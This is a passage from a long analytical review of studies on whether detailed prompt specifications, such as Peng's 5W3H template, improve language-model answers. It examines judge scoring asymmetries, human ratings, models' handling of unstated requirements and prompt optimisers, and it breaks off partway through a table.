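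Peng also discusses a simpler explanation, which is that Claude had less room to improve. Claude started at 4.778 on a scale that stops at 5, so it could gain at most 0.222, and it gained 0.217. Gemini could gain at most 1.044 and gained 1.006. Both models gained nearly all the points available to them, so the difference between their gains comes almost entirely from their starting scores.

Peng gives two reasons to prefer his own explanation. The first is that Gemini ended up level with Claude, which suggests to him that the specification closed a real gap in ability. But a scale with a low ceiling would produce the same result even if Claude's answers were still much better. The second is that the pattern held in all three languages, but it did not quite hold in English, where GPT-4o gained 0.533 and Gemini 0.517.

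A later experiment by Peng also counts against the proposed explanation that stronger models are better at inferring what users want. Peng removed one part of a specification at a time and measured how often models supplied something close to the missing content. Stronger models should have done this more often, but the correlation with capability was practically zero (ρ = −0.029). That result depends on Peng's own capability ranking, which places Gemini 2.5 Pro below GPT-4o.

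The image test by Choi and colleagues left room for scores to rise, because even the best model scored under 50%. They collected 653 real questions from Korean online forums, many as vague as "How do I remove this?", and produced a second version of each that spelled out what the user meant. The second version of that question identifies the metal fitting left on a ceiling after someone has taken down a white hook. A judge model scored the answers against a checklist of required points.

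In Korean, the rewritten questions raised GPT-5-Nano's score by 21.7 percentage points, from 21.2% to 43.0%, and GPT-5's by 9.6. GPT-5-Mini, which sits between the two in ability, gained 7.8, so the gains did not fall steadily as ability rose. In a smaller English test of 100 questions, GPT-5-Nano gained least, at 3.2 points, and GPT-5-Mini gained most, at 6.6. Choi and colleagues infer that small models can fill gaps in a question better when they have had plenty of training data in its language.

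Their evidence is more about missing information than specifications in Peng's sense. The rewritten questions don't specify length, tone or audience. They also describe part of the picture, which would help a model that reads images poorly even if the original question were clear.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, reports that extra rules can help an older model and hurt a newer one. The rules told the model to use only the numbers in a school arithmetic problem and to ignore common sense. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter won't come. When asked only to think step by step, GPT-4o reduced the number of bags twice to account for the absent guests. With the rules, it got the answer right.

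Compared with the step-by-step prompt, the rules raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 93% to 97% but lowered GPT-5's from 96.4% to 94.0%. Khan argues that the stronger model followed the rules too literally. The evidence is weak, since the GPT-4o result comes from a single run on 100 problems. The paper also identifies its GPT-5 version as a preview from October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it isn't clear which model's accuracy fell.

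### Other tests and newer models

Peng lists independent replication as future work, and the outside tests so far use different tasks and prompts. The most similar is *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026), which compared raw prompts with versions improved with a checklist on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The improved prompts averaged 7.50 out of 8, and the raw prompts 5.67. When the model asked clarifying questions instead, the average was 6.67.

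So the general benefit of a fuller prompt doesn't depend on Peng's template or his judge. But the averages combine summarisation, planning, explanation and coding, so they can't be used to test the travel result, which would require knowing whether planning gained less than the other tasks.

*The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 translated journalism between Spanish and Chinese about equally well whichever language the instructions were in. English and Spanish prompts both scored 8.33, and Chinese prompts scored 8.20. This is another reason to suspect that the English losses in Peng's experiments come from the specifications rather than the language, though translation is a narrow task and GPT-5.2 is newer than any model in his main experiments.

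Peng reports only an informal trial of his template on newer models, using GPT-5.3. The model switched to extended reasoning when given a 5W3H prompt, but not when given a simple one. If that happens regularly, a specification could improve an answer just by making the model think for longer, even if the user's original sentence was already clear.

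## What the scores measure, and what human raters and users report

An answer to a detailed specification can score lower than an answer to a simple prompt without being worse for the person who asked. The table gives four possible reasons for a lower score, with requests for a Tokyo guide as examples.

| Reason for the lower score | Example | Did the specification harm the user? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer got worse | To stay under 1,200 words, the model leaves out the directions between stops | Yes |
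| The specification exposed a gap | The traveller asks for step-free routes and the guide has none. The simple prompt's guide had none either, but nobody checked | No |
| The answer obeyed an unwanted constraint | A template fills in "travellers aged 25 to 35", and a retired couple gets a list of nightclubs | Yes |
| The scorer applied a stricter standard | The guide covers 14 attractions and the specification required 15. As a reply to the simple prompt, the same guide would have earned full marks | No |

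When an answer fails to meet a constraint, the failure exposes a gap if the user cared about the constraint and reflects a stricter standard if they didn't. Leaving out step-free routes is a gap for a traveller in a wheelchair, but requiring a fifteenth attraction is a stricter standard, since hardly anyone needs one.

The retired couple's guide scores lower only if the couple score it themselves. A judge that checks the guide against the specification would probably approve of the nightclubs. Peng's first experiment used such a judge, so unwanted constraints are unlikely to have caused its travel loss, but they could make specifications look more useful than they are.

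### Full marks for having no constraints

Besides goal alignment, the judge in the first experiment rated five aspects of each answer's quality. Peng reports these averages, each over 180 answers:

| Rating | Simple prompt | Rendered specification | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 4.994 | 4.972 | −0.022 |
| Specificity | 4.311 | 4.017 | −0.294 |
| Task completion | 4.983 | 4.644 | −0.339 |
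| Overall quality | 4.900 | 4.533 | −0.367 |
| Constraint adherence | 5.000 | 4.467 | −0.533 |

All 180 answers to simple prompts scored 5 for constraint adherence because the prompts contained no constraints to break. Peng calls this *constraint scoring asymmetry* and warns that it can distort any comparison between short and detailed prompts.

Leaving constraint adherence out of the average narrows the gap between the two kinds of prompt from 0.311 to 0.256. Peng writes that this narrows the gap "substantially", but most of the gap remains because the other four ratings were also lower for specifications. He suggests that judges may prefer the shorter, more polished answers that simple prompts produce.

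It seems more likely that the same asymmetry affects several of the ratings. Task completion, for example, measures whether the answer fully accomplished the stated task, and a specification states a much bigger task. The structure rating depends least on what the prompt demanded, and it hardly changed. The drop in specificity is harder to explain this way, since that rating measures whether claims are concrete and backed by evidence. The answers may really have become a little vaguer.

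### How the judge scored goal alignment

Peng introduced goal alignment to get around this problem, but the judge's instructions brought part of it back. Under them, the judge guessed the intent behind a simple prompt but scored answers to specifications against their explicit demands. The second experiment used the same rule, and in discussing that experiment Peng says the rule gives simple prompts a "free pass". He describes the first experiment's judge as blind to the type of prompt, but the judge read the prompt and had to recognise its type to follow the instructions.

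The scoring rule doesn't always favour simple prompts. A specification gives the judge more requirements to find unmet, but also more that an answer can visibly meet, and Peng acknowledges that these visible matches may account for part of the specification's advantage. The score for a simple prompt depends on the judge's guess about what the user wants. In describing the scale, Peng gives the example of a business executive, who probably wants analysis to act on rather than a general overview. A judge with that expectation would mark down a good overview of the car market, while a standard guide to Tokyo would fit the most likely guess about what a tourist wants. The same scoring rule could therefore have enlarged the gain from specifications in business and produced the loss in travel.

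The free pass doesn't fully explain the scores. In English, simple travel prompts scored nearly perfectly for goal alignment but were mediocre for quality. Peng attributes this mismatch to inflated quality scores, even though quality is the lower of the two.

### What kind of marks the travel answers lost

Peng reports how many answers in the first experiment scored 3 for goal alignment. Together with the averages and standard deviations, that is enough to work out the other scores:

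| Goal alignment | Simple prompt | Rendered specification |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 103 | 114 |
| 4 | 36 | 61 |
| 3 | 41 | 5 |

Specifications produced only 11 more perfect scores. Their main effect was to remove almost all the 3s, which matters because a 3 means the answer goes in the wrong direction, while a 4 means it has only minor gaps.

The published effect sizes show that 34 of the 46 scores of 3 in the table came from business tasks, 10 from technical tasks and 2 from travel. Only five of the 46 went to answers to prompts with specifications, so at least 29 of the 60 answers to simple business prompts must have scored 3. In travel, the specification reduced the number of 5s from about 49 to about 33, and nearly all the other answers scored 4.

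The business gain and the travel loss were different in kind. With the specification, many fewer business answers missed the point in the judge's view, while roughly 16 more travel guides had what the judge considered minor gaps. The travel result could reflect a stricter standard, or small but real omissions. It makes it unlikely that specifications ruined the guides.

The literary essay on penalties, one of Peng's examples, probably scored 3 rather than the reported 2. By the same arithmetic, the published figures rule out a 2 for any answer to a simple prompt. Peng also describes the difference between the essay and the decision matrix, which scored 5, as two points.

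### Judging both answers against the same request

In the third experiment, on Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, Peng gave the judge the original task description and the first 8,000 characters of the answer. If that short description was the same for every type of prompt, the judge no longer scored answers to specifications against a longer list of demands. The average loss in score on travel tasks also disappeared.

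This is some of the best evidence that the original loss came from the scoring, but an inconsistency in Peng's account weakens it. In his list of limitations, he says that the judge compared answers to structured prompts with "richer explicit specifications", which contradicts his description of the method. The models and languages also changed between the experiments, so the judge's instructions may not be the reason the loss disappeared.

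The 8,000-character limit is a smaller problem. Most Chinese reports fit within it, but it allows only about 1,300 words of English, so the judge would have missed the end of a 2,000-word English report. English answers to the AI-expanded specifications still averaged above 4.9, so the cutoff can't have lowered their scores much.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested more directly what happens when judges know what the user wants. They collected 1,881 requests that three language models agreed were missing context. For each request, models wrote follow-up questions with several plausible answers, and one answer to each question was chosen to describe an imaginary user. In one example, a request for a five-day Swiss itinerary starting from Basel, the follow-up questions cover the budget, the traveller's interests and whether anyone else is coming.

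Human and model judges then compared answers from pairs of models, with or without this context. Judges who had the context applied the same context to both answers. Context raised agreement between model judges by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points and between human judges by 3 to 5, and it sometimes reversed which model won. With context, judges also relied on surface features such as style 5 to 7 percentage points less often.

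The Swiss example makes the near-perfect scores for simple travel prompts less reassuring. A judge who knows nothing about the traveller, and so guesses what a typical tourist would want, could give a high score to an itinerary full of luxury hotels that is useless to someone on a tight budget.

Malaviya and colleagues also found that context affected model judges more than human ones. They suggest that models may check more systematically whether an answer meets each explicit constraint. A judge like this would be especially likely to mark down a good travel guide for having 14 attractions. The models in this experiment, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer judges may weigh constraints more sensibly.

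### The judge's preference for its own answers

In the first experiment, DeepSeek-V3 gave its own answers to simple prompts an average of 4.933 for goal alignment, far higher than the averages it gave the other two models' answers. Peng attributes this to bias, but DeepSeek-V3 may have written better answers, and we can't tell which explanation is right from an experiment with one judge.

Simple prompts give a particular reason to expect bias, because DeepSeek-V3 had to guess what the user wanted both when it answered and when it judged the answer. The two guesses would usually match, so the answer would look well aligned even if both were wrong. If a student asks for a market analysis and DeepSeek-V3 writes one for investors, it may also assume that the user is an investor when it judges the answer.

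A specification leaves less to guess, but DeepSeek-V3 also gave perfect scores to its own answers to specifications. If this was bias, it raised scores for both kinds of prompt.

In Peng's third experiment, DeepSeek-V3 judged only other companies' models, so it could not favor its own answers. Malaviya and colleagues used five model judges for each comparison, none of which had written either answer.

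### Two human raters

In a later experiment, Peng removed parts of specifications and had two research collaborators score 60 of the answers without seeing the judge's scores. One knew the 5W3H template, and the other had never used it.

Peng chose the 60 answers from four groups, partly using a second, more detailed score. For that score, the judge compared the answer with the full specification one dimension at a time.

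| Group | Answers | Judge | Rater who knew 5W3H | Rater new to 5W3H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gave 5, but the detailed score was low | 25 | 5.00 | 3.04 | 3.20 |
| Judge gave 5, and the detailed score was high | 15 | 5.00 | 3.67 | 4.13 |
| Prompt contained the full specification | 10 | 4.90 | 4.20 | 3.60 |
| Judge gave 3 or less | 10 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 3.60 |

The two human raters gave the 25 answers in the first group an average of 3.12, almost two points below the judge's perfect score. The gap is larger than for a typical answer because Peng picked these 25 for having a suspiciously low detailed score. But the raters also scored the 15 answers that did well on both scores 1.1 points lower than the judge did. A 5 from DeepSeek-V3 therefore doesn't guarantee that a person would find the answer ready to use.

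The two raters hardly agreed with each other either. Cohen's kappa for goal alignment was 0.006, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The usual form of kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, so it can be low even when the raters' scores are close.

These raters differed in more than small details, though. The one who knew 5W3H scored the answers to full specifications 1.8 points higher, on average, than the answers that the judge disliked. The newcomer gave both groups the same average, 3.60. With only ten answers in each group, chance could explain some of that difference. Knowing the template may also teach people to value what it requires.

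Peng argues that the detailed score is a better guide to human opinion. Its correlation with the average human rating was 0.695, compared with 0.251 for goal alignment. The gap probably overstates the detailed score's advantage, because the judge gave 49 of the 60 answers a goal-alignment score of 5, which left little variation to correlate with the human ratings. Still, checking an answer one dimension at a time seems easier to do consistently than giving it a single mark.

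The main limitation for the travel loss is that none of the 60 answers came from a simple prompt. Every prompt contained either a full specification or one with a single part removed, so the raters' harshness doesn't show which type of prompt people would prefer. If the raters were equally harsh on both types, the differences between prompts would stay the same.

### Surveys of people who used the template

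Peng surveyed 20 people who had used his 5W3H platform. They recalled that before adopting the template they needed an average of 3.33 follow-up messages to get a usable answer, and 1.13 afterwards. The first figure leaves out two people who had rarely used AI before.

The survey is weak evidence that the template caused the change. People who found it unhelpful had probably stopped using it, and those who continued may have become better at using AI in the meantime. They also had to remember their earlier habits and choose from ranges such as "3–4 rounds", which Peng converted to midpoints.

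He also reports that answers with higher goal alignment needed fewer follow-ups, with a correlation of −0.67, and treats this as a sign that both measures work. But his scale defines a score of 2 as an answer that needs at least three follow-up messages, so the correlation is partly a result of the definition.

Peng later ran a study in which 50 people each chose a real task and tried it three times, in a new chat each time, on the AI model they normally used. They first typed a single sentence, then used an AI-expanded specification unchanged, and finally used the same specification after correcting it themselves. Average satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 5 rose from 3.16 to 3.66 and then 4.04. Participants also reported needing fewer rounds of interaction with the template, 1.62 compared with 4.05.

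This design has an important advantage over the LLM judge because the participants knew what they wanted and could apply the same standard to all three answers. An unwanted constraint would also count against the specification, since a participant planning a trip with small children would notice if the template had assumed a couple in their twenties.

Everyone made the three attempts in the same order. By the third, a participant had already read two answers and probably had a clearer idea of what to ask for. Some of the improvement would have happened even if they had just written a better sentence each time. Peng calls this a fundamental limitation and says the study can't separate practice from the effect of the template.

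Sixteen participants said that the expanded specification needed no changes, so their second and third prompts should have been nearly identical. If their satisfaction rose anyway, repetition would be the likely cause, but Peng doesn't report their scores separately.

The participants weren't typical users either. Peng recruited them through personal networks and social media, and 64% worked in technology or engineering. A few misunderstood the procedure and rated the expanded prompt as if it were the final answer, which probably lowered the scores for specifications. Peng also doesn't separate the results by type of task, so it's unclear whether people planning trips benefited less than people writing reports.

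### Planning a vacation in Europe

A small human-scored comparison by Ghosh, separate from Peng's research, includes travel. The raw planning prompt was "Plan a vacation in Europe". The improved version followed a checklist covering the model's role, the context and the format of the answer, and added details such as budget, travel style and food preferences.

The checklist raised the average planning score from 5.50 to 7.17 out of 8. When the model asked clarifying questions first, the average was 6.50. The checklist's gain for planning was about the same as for summarisation, twice that for explanation, and about half that for coding.

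This differs from Peng's travel result, but the starting prompts also differed. Peng's simple travel prompts already named a destination, whereas "Plan a vacation in Europe" leaves the model to choose among dozens of countries. The comparison suggests that the wording of the short request matters more than whether it is about travel.

The scoring should also have favoured the raw prompt, because a quarter of the marks were for following the stated constraints, and a prompt with no constraints is easy to follow. The checklist prompt still scored higher, and its answers used fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) across all the tasks.

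The experiment was small, however, and the scorers weren't independent. The averages imply six planning answers for each type of prompt. Three people each ran one of the three models and scored its answers, knowing which prompt had produced them. If they expected the checklist to work, they may have scored the answers it produced more generously.

### Randomised experiments with software that improves prompts

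In *PromptPilot*, Gutheil, Müller and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 80 people to work with an ordinary language model or with one that had a prompting assistant. The assistant checks the user's prompt for problems such as a missing audience or purpose, asks the user about them and suggests a better prompt. The user can edit the suggestion before sending it.

Participants completed three realistic work-related writing tasks. The median performance score was 78.3 with the assistant and 61.7 without it (p = 0.045, d = 0.56). Random assignment rules out the practice effect that complicates Peng's study of 50 people. Both groups had the same assignments, so the standard shouldn't have depended on what each person put in the prompt. However, the p-value is just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and a repeat of the study could find a much smaller benefit.

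The assistant asks for missing details, whereas Peng's expansion tool guesses them. That difference could matter a great deal, because a guess can add a constraint the user never wanted. The largest experiments on automatic rewriting, which involve images, show how much damage such guesses can do.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to copy a target picture by writing prompts for an image generator. Each person had at least ten attempts and could win a bonus for a close copy. The researchers randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting each prompt first. GPT-4 typically added details or reorganised the text, and participants didn't know their prompts were being rewritten.

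DALL-E 3 produced closer copies of the target picture than DALL-E 2, but GPT-4's hidden rewriting of prompts removed 58% of that improvement. The target was fixed before anyone wrote a prompt, so a stricter standard can't explain the loss. The rewriting made the pictures less similar to what participants were trying to make. If anything, the experiment understates the harm, because GPT-4 still changed some prompts in the group that was supposed to get no rewriting.

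The journal version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* adds a second experiment, bringing the total to 3,750 people. In it, participants designed a logo for an imaginary organisation from a short description, with no target to copy. Automatic rewriting slightly improved the results.

Extra detail hurt in the copying task and helped with the logo, where the goal was open. This only partly matches Peng's pattern, because the goal of the copying task was clear only to the participant. GPT-4 couldn't see the target picture, so any detail it added beyond the participant's description was a guess, and most wrong guesses would make the copy worse. With a logo, many different additions could produce a good design.

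In the copying task, about half of the improvement from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 came from participants changing their prompts as they saw what the newer model could do. In the logo task, such changes accounted for only about 7% of the improvement. Participants in the copying task could see the target, so they knew which details to add, and those details helped far more because only one picture was acceptable.

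## Which requirements models meet without being told

Yang and colleagues measured how often constraints are redundant by leaving requirements out of prompts and checking whether the answers still met them. Peng similarly removed parts of specifications. In both studies, models supplied conventional details much more often than details that depend on a particular user or situation.

### Sixty requirements, stated and omitted

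Yang and colleagues chose three tasks that a developer might build a product around: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. They compiled 20 requirements for each. Some came from prompts that developers had published. GPT-4o proposed the others, either by predicting how a model might fail or by examining the mistakes of smaller models. The team kept any proposal that at least one of three annotators thought important. The travel list includes a friendly tone, suggestions for public transport, visa rules and a safety section for people travelling alone.

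Each prompt contained a one-line task description and 10 of the 20 requirements. Each task had 20 prompts, and every requirement appeared in ten of them. The models were GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all old by December 2026.

A separate checker tested each answer for each requirement, using either a short Python script or a language model with a step-by-step plan. A human reviewer agreed with the language model's verdicts 95.6% of the time on average. The checker applied the same test whether or not the prompt had stated the requirement, which avoids the lenient grading of short prompts that complicates Peng's first experiment.

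Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the share of answers that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement in at least 98% of its answers. Yang and colleagues say the model "guessed" these requirements.

The 98% cut-off is strict, so a model may meet a requirement in most of its answers without being counted as having guessed it. In two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, models guessed only 25.1% of unstated requirements, but their answers met unstated requirements 59.5% of the time, compared with 83.6% when the prompt stated them. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models follow instructions in long conversations, discards a constraint as too easy unless at least 70% of answers break it when the prompt leaves it out. A requirement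 that models meet half the time by default would therefore be too easy for *SEQUOR*, even though Yang and colleagues would not count it as guessed.

The prompts that omitted requirements still listed ten others, some of which hinted at the missing ones. For example, one travel requirement is to ask about the user's interests, and another is to ask follow-up questions when the user hasn't given any preferences. A prompt that states the first implies much of the second. A one-sentence request has no such hints, so models might guess fewer requirements from it.

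### What models guessed

| Kind of requirement | Number | Share of cases guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 5 | 70.7% |
| Content | 45 | 39.9% |
| Style | 10 | 32.0% |
| Applies to every input | 36 | 53.2% |
| Applies only to some inputs | 24 | 22.9% |
| From developers' prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
| From brainstorming | 14 | 40.0% |
| From mistakes of smaller models | 25 | 21.5% |

Without being told, models were best at meeting format requirements, such as opening with a short summary. Yang and colleagues suggest that companies train these habits into models because nearly everyone wants them. That is plausible, but the 70.7% comes from only five requirements, so one unusual requirement could have changed it a lot.

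Models were much worse at conditional requirements, such as visa reminders and weather warnings, even though the checker counted these as met whenever they didn't apply. If half of the requests involved foreign travel, a model that never mentioned visas would still score 50% on that requirement.

The requirements from developers' own prompts were often redundant, since models met 65.2% of them without being told. Only three of the 21 requirements were conditional. Developers seem to write down mostly what models already do and to leave out the conditional requirements that models miss.

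Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers built the list. The requirements drawn from smaller models' mistakes were bound to include things that models tend to forget. The overall figure of 41.1% therefore depends on the mix of sources. A list taken only from developers' prompts would have given 65.2%.

Yang and colleagues also work out why developers overlook conditional requirements. Suppose a developer reads sample answers until a problem shows up. The number of answers needed to find it with probability s is:

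N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − p)

Here p, the chance that a single answer reveals the problem, is the chance that the requirement applies, times the chance that the answer then violates it, times the chance that the developer notices. If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs and models violate it half the time, p is 0.1 even for a developer who notices every violation. That developer would need to read 29 answers to have a 95% chance of finding the problem, and would have a 41% chance after reading five.

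### Defaults change when the model does

A model may also meet an unstated requirement with one prompt and miss it with another. The share of answers that met a given unstated requirement varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice that for stated requirements.

Updating a model can also make it worse at meeting unstated requirements. Yang and colleagues compared three 2024 releases of GPT-4o, and Llama 3 with versions 3.1 and 3.3. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. Such large losses were still uncommon, and the difference was about three more per hundred requirements. Between May and August 2024, for example, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write product descriptions that readers could skim.

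Newer models show the same instability. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's small Haiku models keep doctests, which are tests written inside a Python program's documentation, by default. Claude Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept all of them again.

### Why stating everything isn't the answer

One response would be to state every requirement in the prompt. When the prompt contained a single requirement, GPT-4o and Llama met it 98.7% of the time on average. When the prompt contained 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 79.7%, so on average GPT-4o missed about three and Llama about four.

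Some requirements conflicted with each other. For instance, an explanation for beginners is harder to write if it must also describe the program's libraries and error handling. Yang and colleagues found clear conflicts in 11.4% of pairs of requirements. But accuracy also fell on other requirements without an obvious conflict. GPT-4o's accuracy on the requirement to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points as the list grew from one requirement to 19.

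This is a reason to drop redundant requirements, but a weak reason to drop ones the model would otherwise miss. In health advice and lesson planning, models met an average of 78.5% of requirements when the prompt listed 19, compared with 59.5% of unstated requirements.

### Searching for the best subset

Yang and colleagues built an optimiser that decides which requirements a prompt should state. It represents a prompt as a list of ones and zeros, r = (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ), where rᵢ is 1 if the prompt states requirement i and 0 if it doesn't. The optimiser looks for:

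r* = arg max f(r), over all r in {0, 1}ⁿ

The function f(r) is the average accuracy on all the requirements, including those the prompt omits. Dropping a requirement therefore helps only if the model meets it by default or the shorter list improves accuracy on the others enough to offset the loss.

A list of 19 requirements has 524,288 possible subsets, and the optimiser could test only nine prompts. It used a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, a standard method that compares the choices in high-scoring and low-scoring trials and tries combinations that resemble the better ones. The table shows its results with Llama 3.3 70B, next to those of a general prompt-improvement tool from OpenAI that had no access to the checkers.

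| Task | 19 requirements stated | OpenAI's tool | Subset optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining code | 75.4% (342 tokens) | 77.4% (765 tokens) | 77.3% (187 tokens) |
| Travel advice | 80.3% (299 tokens) | 79.8% (1,233 tokens) | 81.0% (170 tokens) |
| Product descriptions | 83.5% (303 tokens) | 84.5% (664 tokens) | 92.2% (147 tokens) |

The subset optimiser raised accuracy by 3.8 points on average. Yang and colleagues report that it shortened prompts by 41% to 45%, although the averages in the table imply a 51% reduction for product descriptions. The optimiser dropped 77.0% of the format requirements, compared with 52.8% of all requirements, as one would expect if models follow most format conventions without being told.

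About three-quarters of the total gain came from product descriptions. The 0.7-point gain in travel is smaller than the normal variation between prompts. The optimiser also cut the travel prompt by 43% without losing accuracy, which is the more useful result. OpenAI's tool made the travel prompt four times as long without improving the results. Similarly, AI-expanded specifications did no better than a single sentence in some of Peng's experiments.

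A second optimiser, which rewrote the prompt using a score for every requirement, improved accuracy more than choosing a subset did, with a gain of 5.8 points. It grouped related requirements and ordered them more logically, but its prompts were longer.

Both optimisers can handle only requirements that someone has already thought of and written a checker for. The function f(r) also gives every requirement the same weight, so omitting a visa reminder counts the same as lacking enthusiasm about foreign cultures, although only the missing reminder can leave a traveller stuck at the border.

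### Deleting one part of a specification

Peng's removal experiment used ten travel, ten business and ten technical tasks, each with a full 5W3H specification. He always kept What and deleted each of the other seven dimensions in turn. Six models answered in Chinese, and three of them also answered in English and Japanese, which gave 2,520 answers to incomplete specifications.

DeepSeek-V3 gave each dimension 0, 0.5 or 1 for the detailed score that the two human raters had checked. Peng counted a deleted detail as recovered if that score was at least 0.7.

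Models recovered the missing detail in 51.4% of travel cases, 22.7% of business cases and 20.5% of technical cases. They did best when Peng deleted How-to-do (55.0%) and worst when he deleted Who (15.6%). This is probably because city guides and market reports have standard structures, but it is hard to tell from a market report's title who will read it.

The ranking only partly matches the labels Peng gave these domains after his first experiment. Travel ranks as the least ambiguous, as he said. But he called business tasks more ambiguous than technical ones, although models recovered slightly more in business.

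It is also unclear what Peng counted as recovery. His definition seems to apply the threshold to the weighted total for all eight dimensions, so an answer could pass without the deleted detail by doing well on the other seven. His other figures suggest he used the score for the deleted dimension alone. At least 670 of the 1,260 Chinese answers had totals of 0.8 or more, and if all of those counted, English could not have had the higher recovery rate he reports. But if he did use the single score, his extra checks with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 could not have changed anything, because a dimension can score only 0, 0.5 or 1. The percentages are safer for comparing domains than for estimating how often models fill gaps correctly.

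In 54.1% of the recovered cases, the answer scored higher after the deletion than with the full specification, which Peng calls *super-recovery*. Some of this is a selection effect, because he picked out the cases that scored well after the deletion and then compared them with their earlier scores. Shorter specifications may also be easier to follow, which would make some of the improvement real.

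### A plausible default and the user's intent

Even a recovered detail may not be what a real user wanted. When Peng deleted the location from travel specifications, models recovered it in 85% of cases. But when he asked GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to judge from only a task's title and type whether each detail was predictable, both called the location predictable in only one of ten travel tasks.

Peng's specification for a New York guide shows how both figures can be right. Its Where field specifies a focus on Manhattan, trips to Brooklyn and Queens, and areas such as SoHo and Greenwich Village. Without that field, the title is still "Five-Day Travel Guide to New York", and almost any such guide will focus on Manhattan and cover several of the same areas. The judge gives credit for the overlap, even though nobody could have predicted the exact list.

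Suppose a second traveller is staying with a sister in the Bronx and wants to spend most of the trip nearby. The model would write the same guide to Manhattan, which would be of little use. This default is equally plausible for both travellers, but it matches only what the first one wants.

The experiment couldn't detect this failure because it used a specification without an actual traveller. The New York specification came from Peng's own platform. If a language model filled in the travel specifications there, a high recovery rate partly means that different models produce similar guides to the same city.

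Across all combinations of domain and dimension, the predictability labels had almost no relation to recovery (ρ = 0.157, p = 0.496). The two models agreed on only 55.2% of the labels, so the labels may be unreliable.

A wrong default can be hard to spot, because a market analysis written for the wrong reader can still have a sensible structure and relevant figures.

Asking the model again may not reveal the error either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on short Python tasks with details missing. Depending on the model and test set, all ten attempts at a task produced programs that behaved the same way for 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks. The models often settled on a reading the task's author hadn't intended.

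Software that improves prompts also cannot restore what the user left out. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that optimising incomplete medical and coding prompts brought only marginal gains, because the missing information had to come from the user.

### Newer models

Recent models still miss many unstated requirements, even in travel. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 AI agents in *TREK* on planning trips with flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars. Most tasks involved travellers, such as families with children or disabled people, who need facilities that the request doesn't list. The strongest agent, GPT-5.6, met these needs in only 46.3% of the tasks where they applied. It succeeded at least 86.7% of the time on every other aspect of the plan, such as the budget.

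This result is compatible with Peng's high recovery rate for travel because Peng deleted details that suit most tourists, whereas *TREK* tests needs that only some travellers have. Those needs resemble the conditional requirements that models missed most often in the study by Yang and colleagues. However, *TREK* uses a fixed table of required facilities, so it could fail a plan that a real family would be happy with.

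Shopping agents also have trouble with unstated requirements. *EComAgentBench* (2026) found that seven models averaged 51.8% accuracy when a request left at most one requirement implicit, but 27.2% when it left three or more implicit. Adding explicit requirements caused no similar drop.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) reports a comparable figure for everyday phone tasks. In one, a user turns on "do not disturb" during a medical appointment and probably still wants calls from emergency contacts. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the unstated requirements in 48.3% of scenarios. That figure is a poor estimate of performance in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

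Sometimes a model can follow a rule but doesn't until the prompt states it. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), models answered questions that their reference material covered only in part. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, but made none after the researchers added one sentence telling it to stay within the material.

Even the success with formatting applies mainly to common conventions. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 720 requests that no option could satisfy, such as a search for an apartment when none met the budget and commute limits. The model was supposed to propose the smallest change to the limits and name the resulting choice. It recognised that the limits had to change in all 720 cases, but every answer failed the full check because the choice wasn't in the expected field. Some answers gave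 it in a different field, and the prompt hadn't clearly said which one to use. Many readers would have accepted those answers, but a program expecting a particular field would not.

Telling a model who the reader is may not be enough either. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) found that a message listing what a reply must contain cut the rate of unusable replies from 52% to 43% across eight models. A notice about the reader lowered it only to 50%, a drop that could be due to chance. Models recovered the audience least often in Peng's experiment, which is a reason to name it in the prompt, but these results suggest that users should also spell out what that audience needs.

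### What defaults reveal about ambiguity

The studies by Yang and Peng support a modest version of the ambiguity theory, in which models do well by default when most people making a request want the same thing, and badly when the right answer depends on who is asking. That would help explain why simple travel prompts scored highly in Peng's first experiment and simple business prompts didn't.

But neither study measured ambiguity, and a model's default behavior is a poor measure of it. The request to keep doctests during an edit was no clearer for Haiku 3 than for Haiku 3.5, yet one model kept them all and the other removed them all.

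In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) test ambiguity separately from missing information. They gave AI agents, running on models including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, 48 computer tasks, such as setting the access permissions on a directory, and made the goal, context or restrictions either ambiguous or missing. The table shows how often the agents finished the task without breaking a restriction. With full instructions, they did so 76.5% of the time.

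| What the researchers changed | Made ambiguous | Left out |
|---|---|---|
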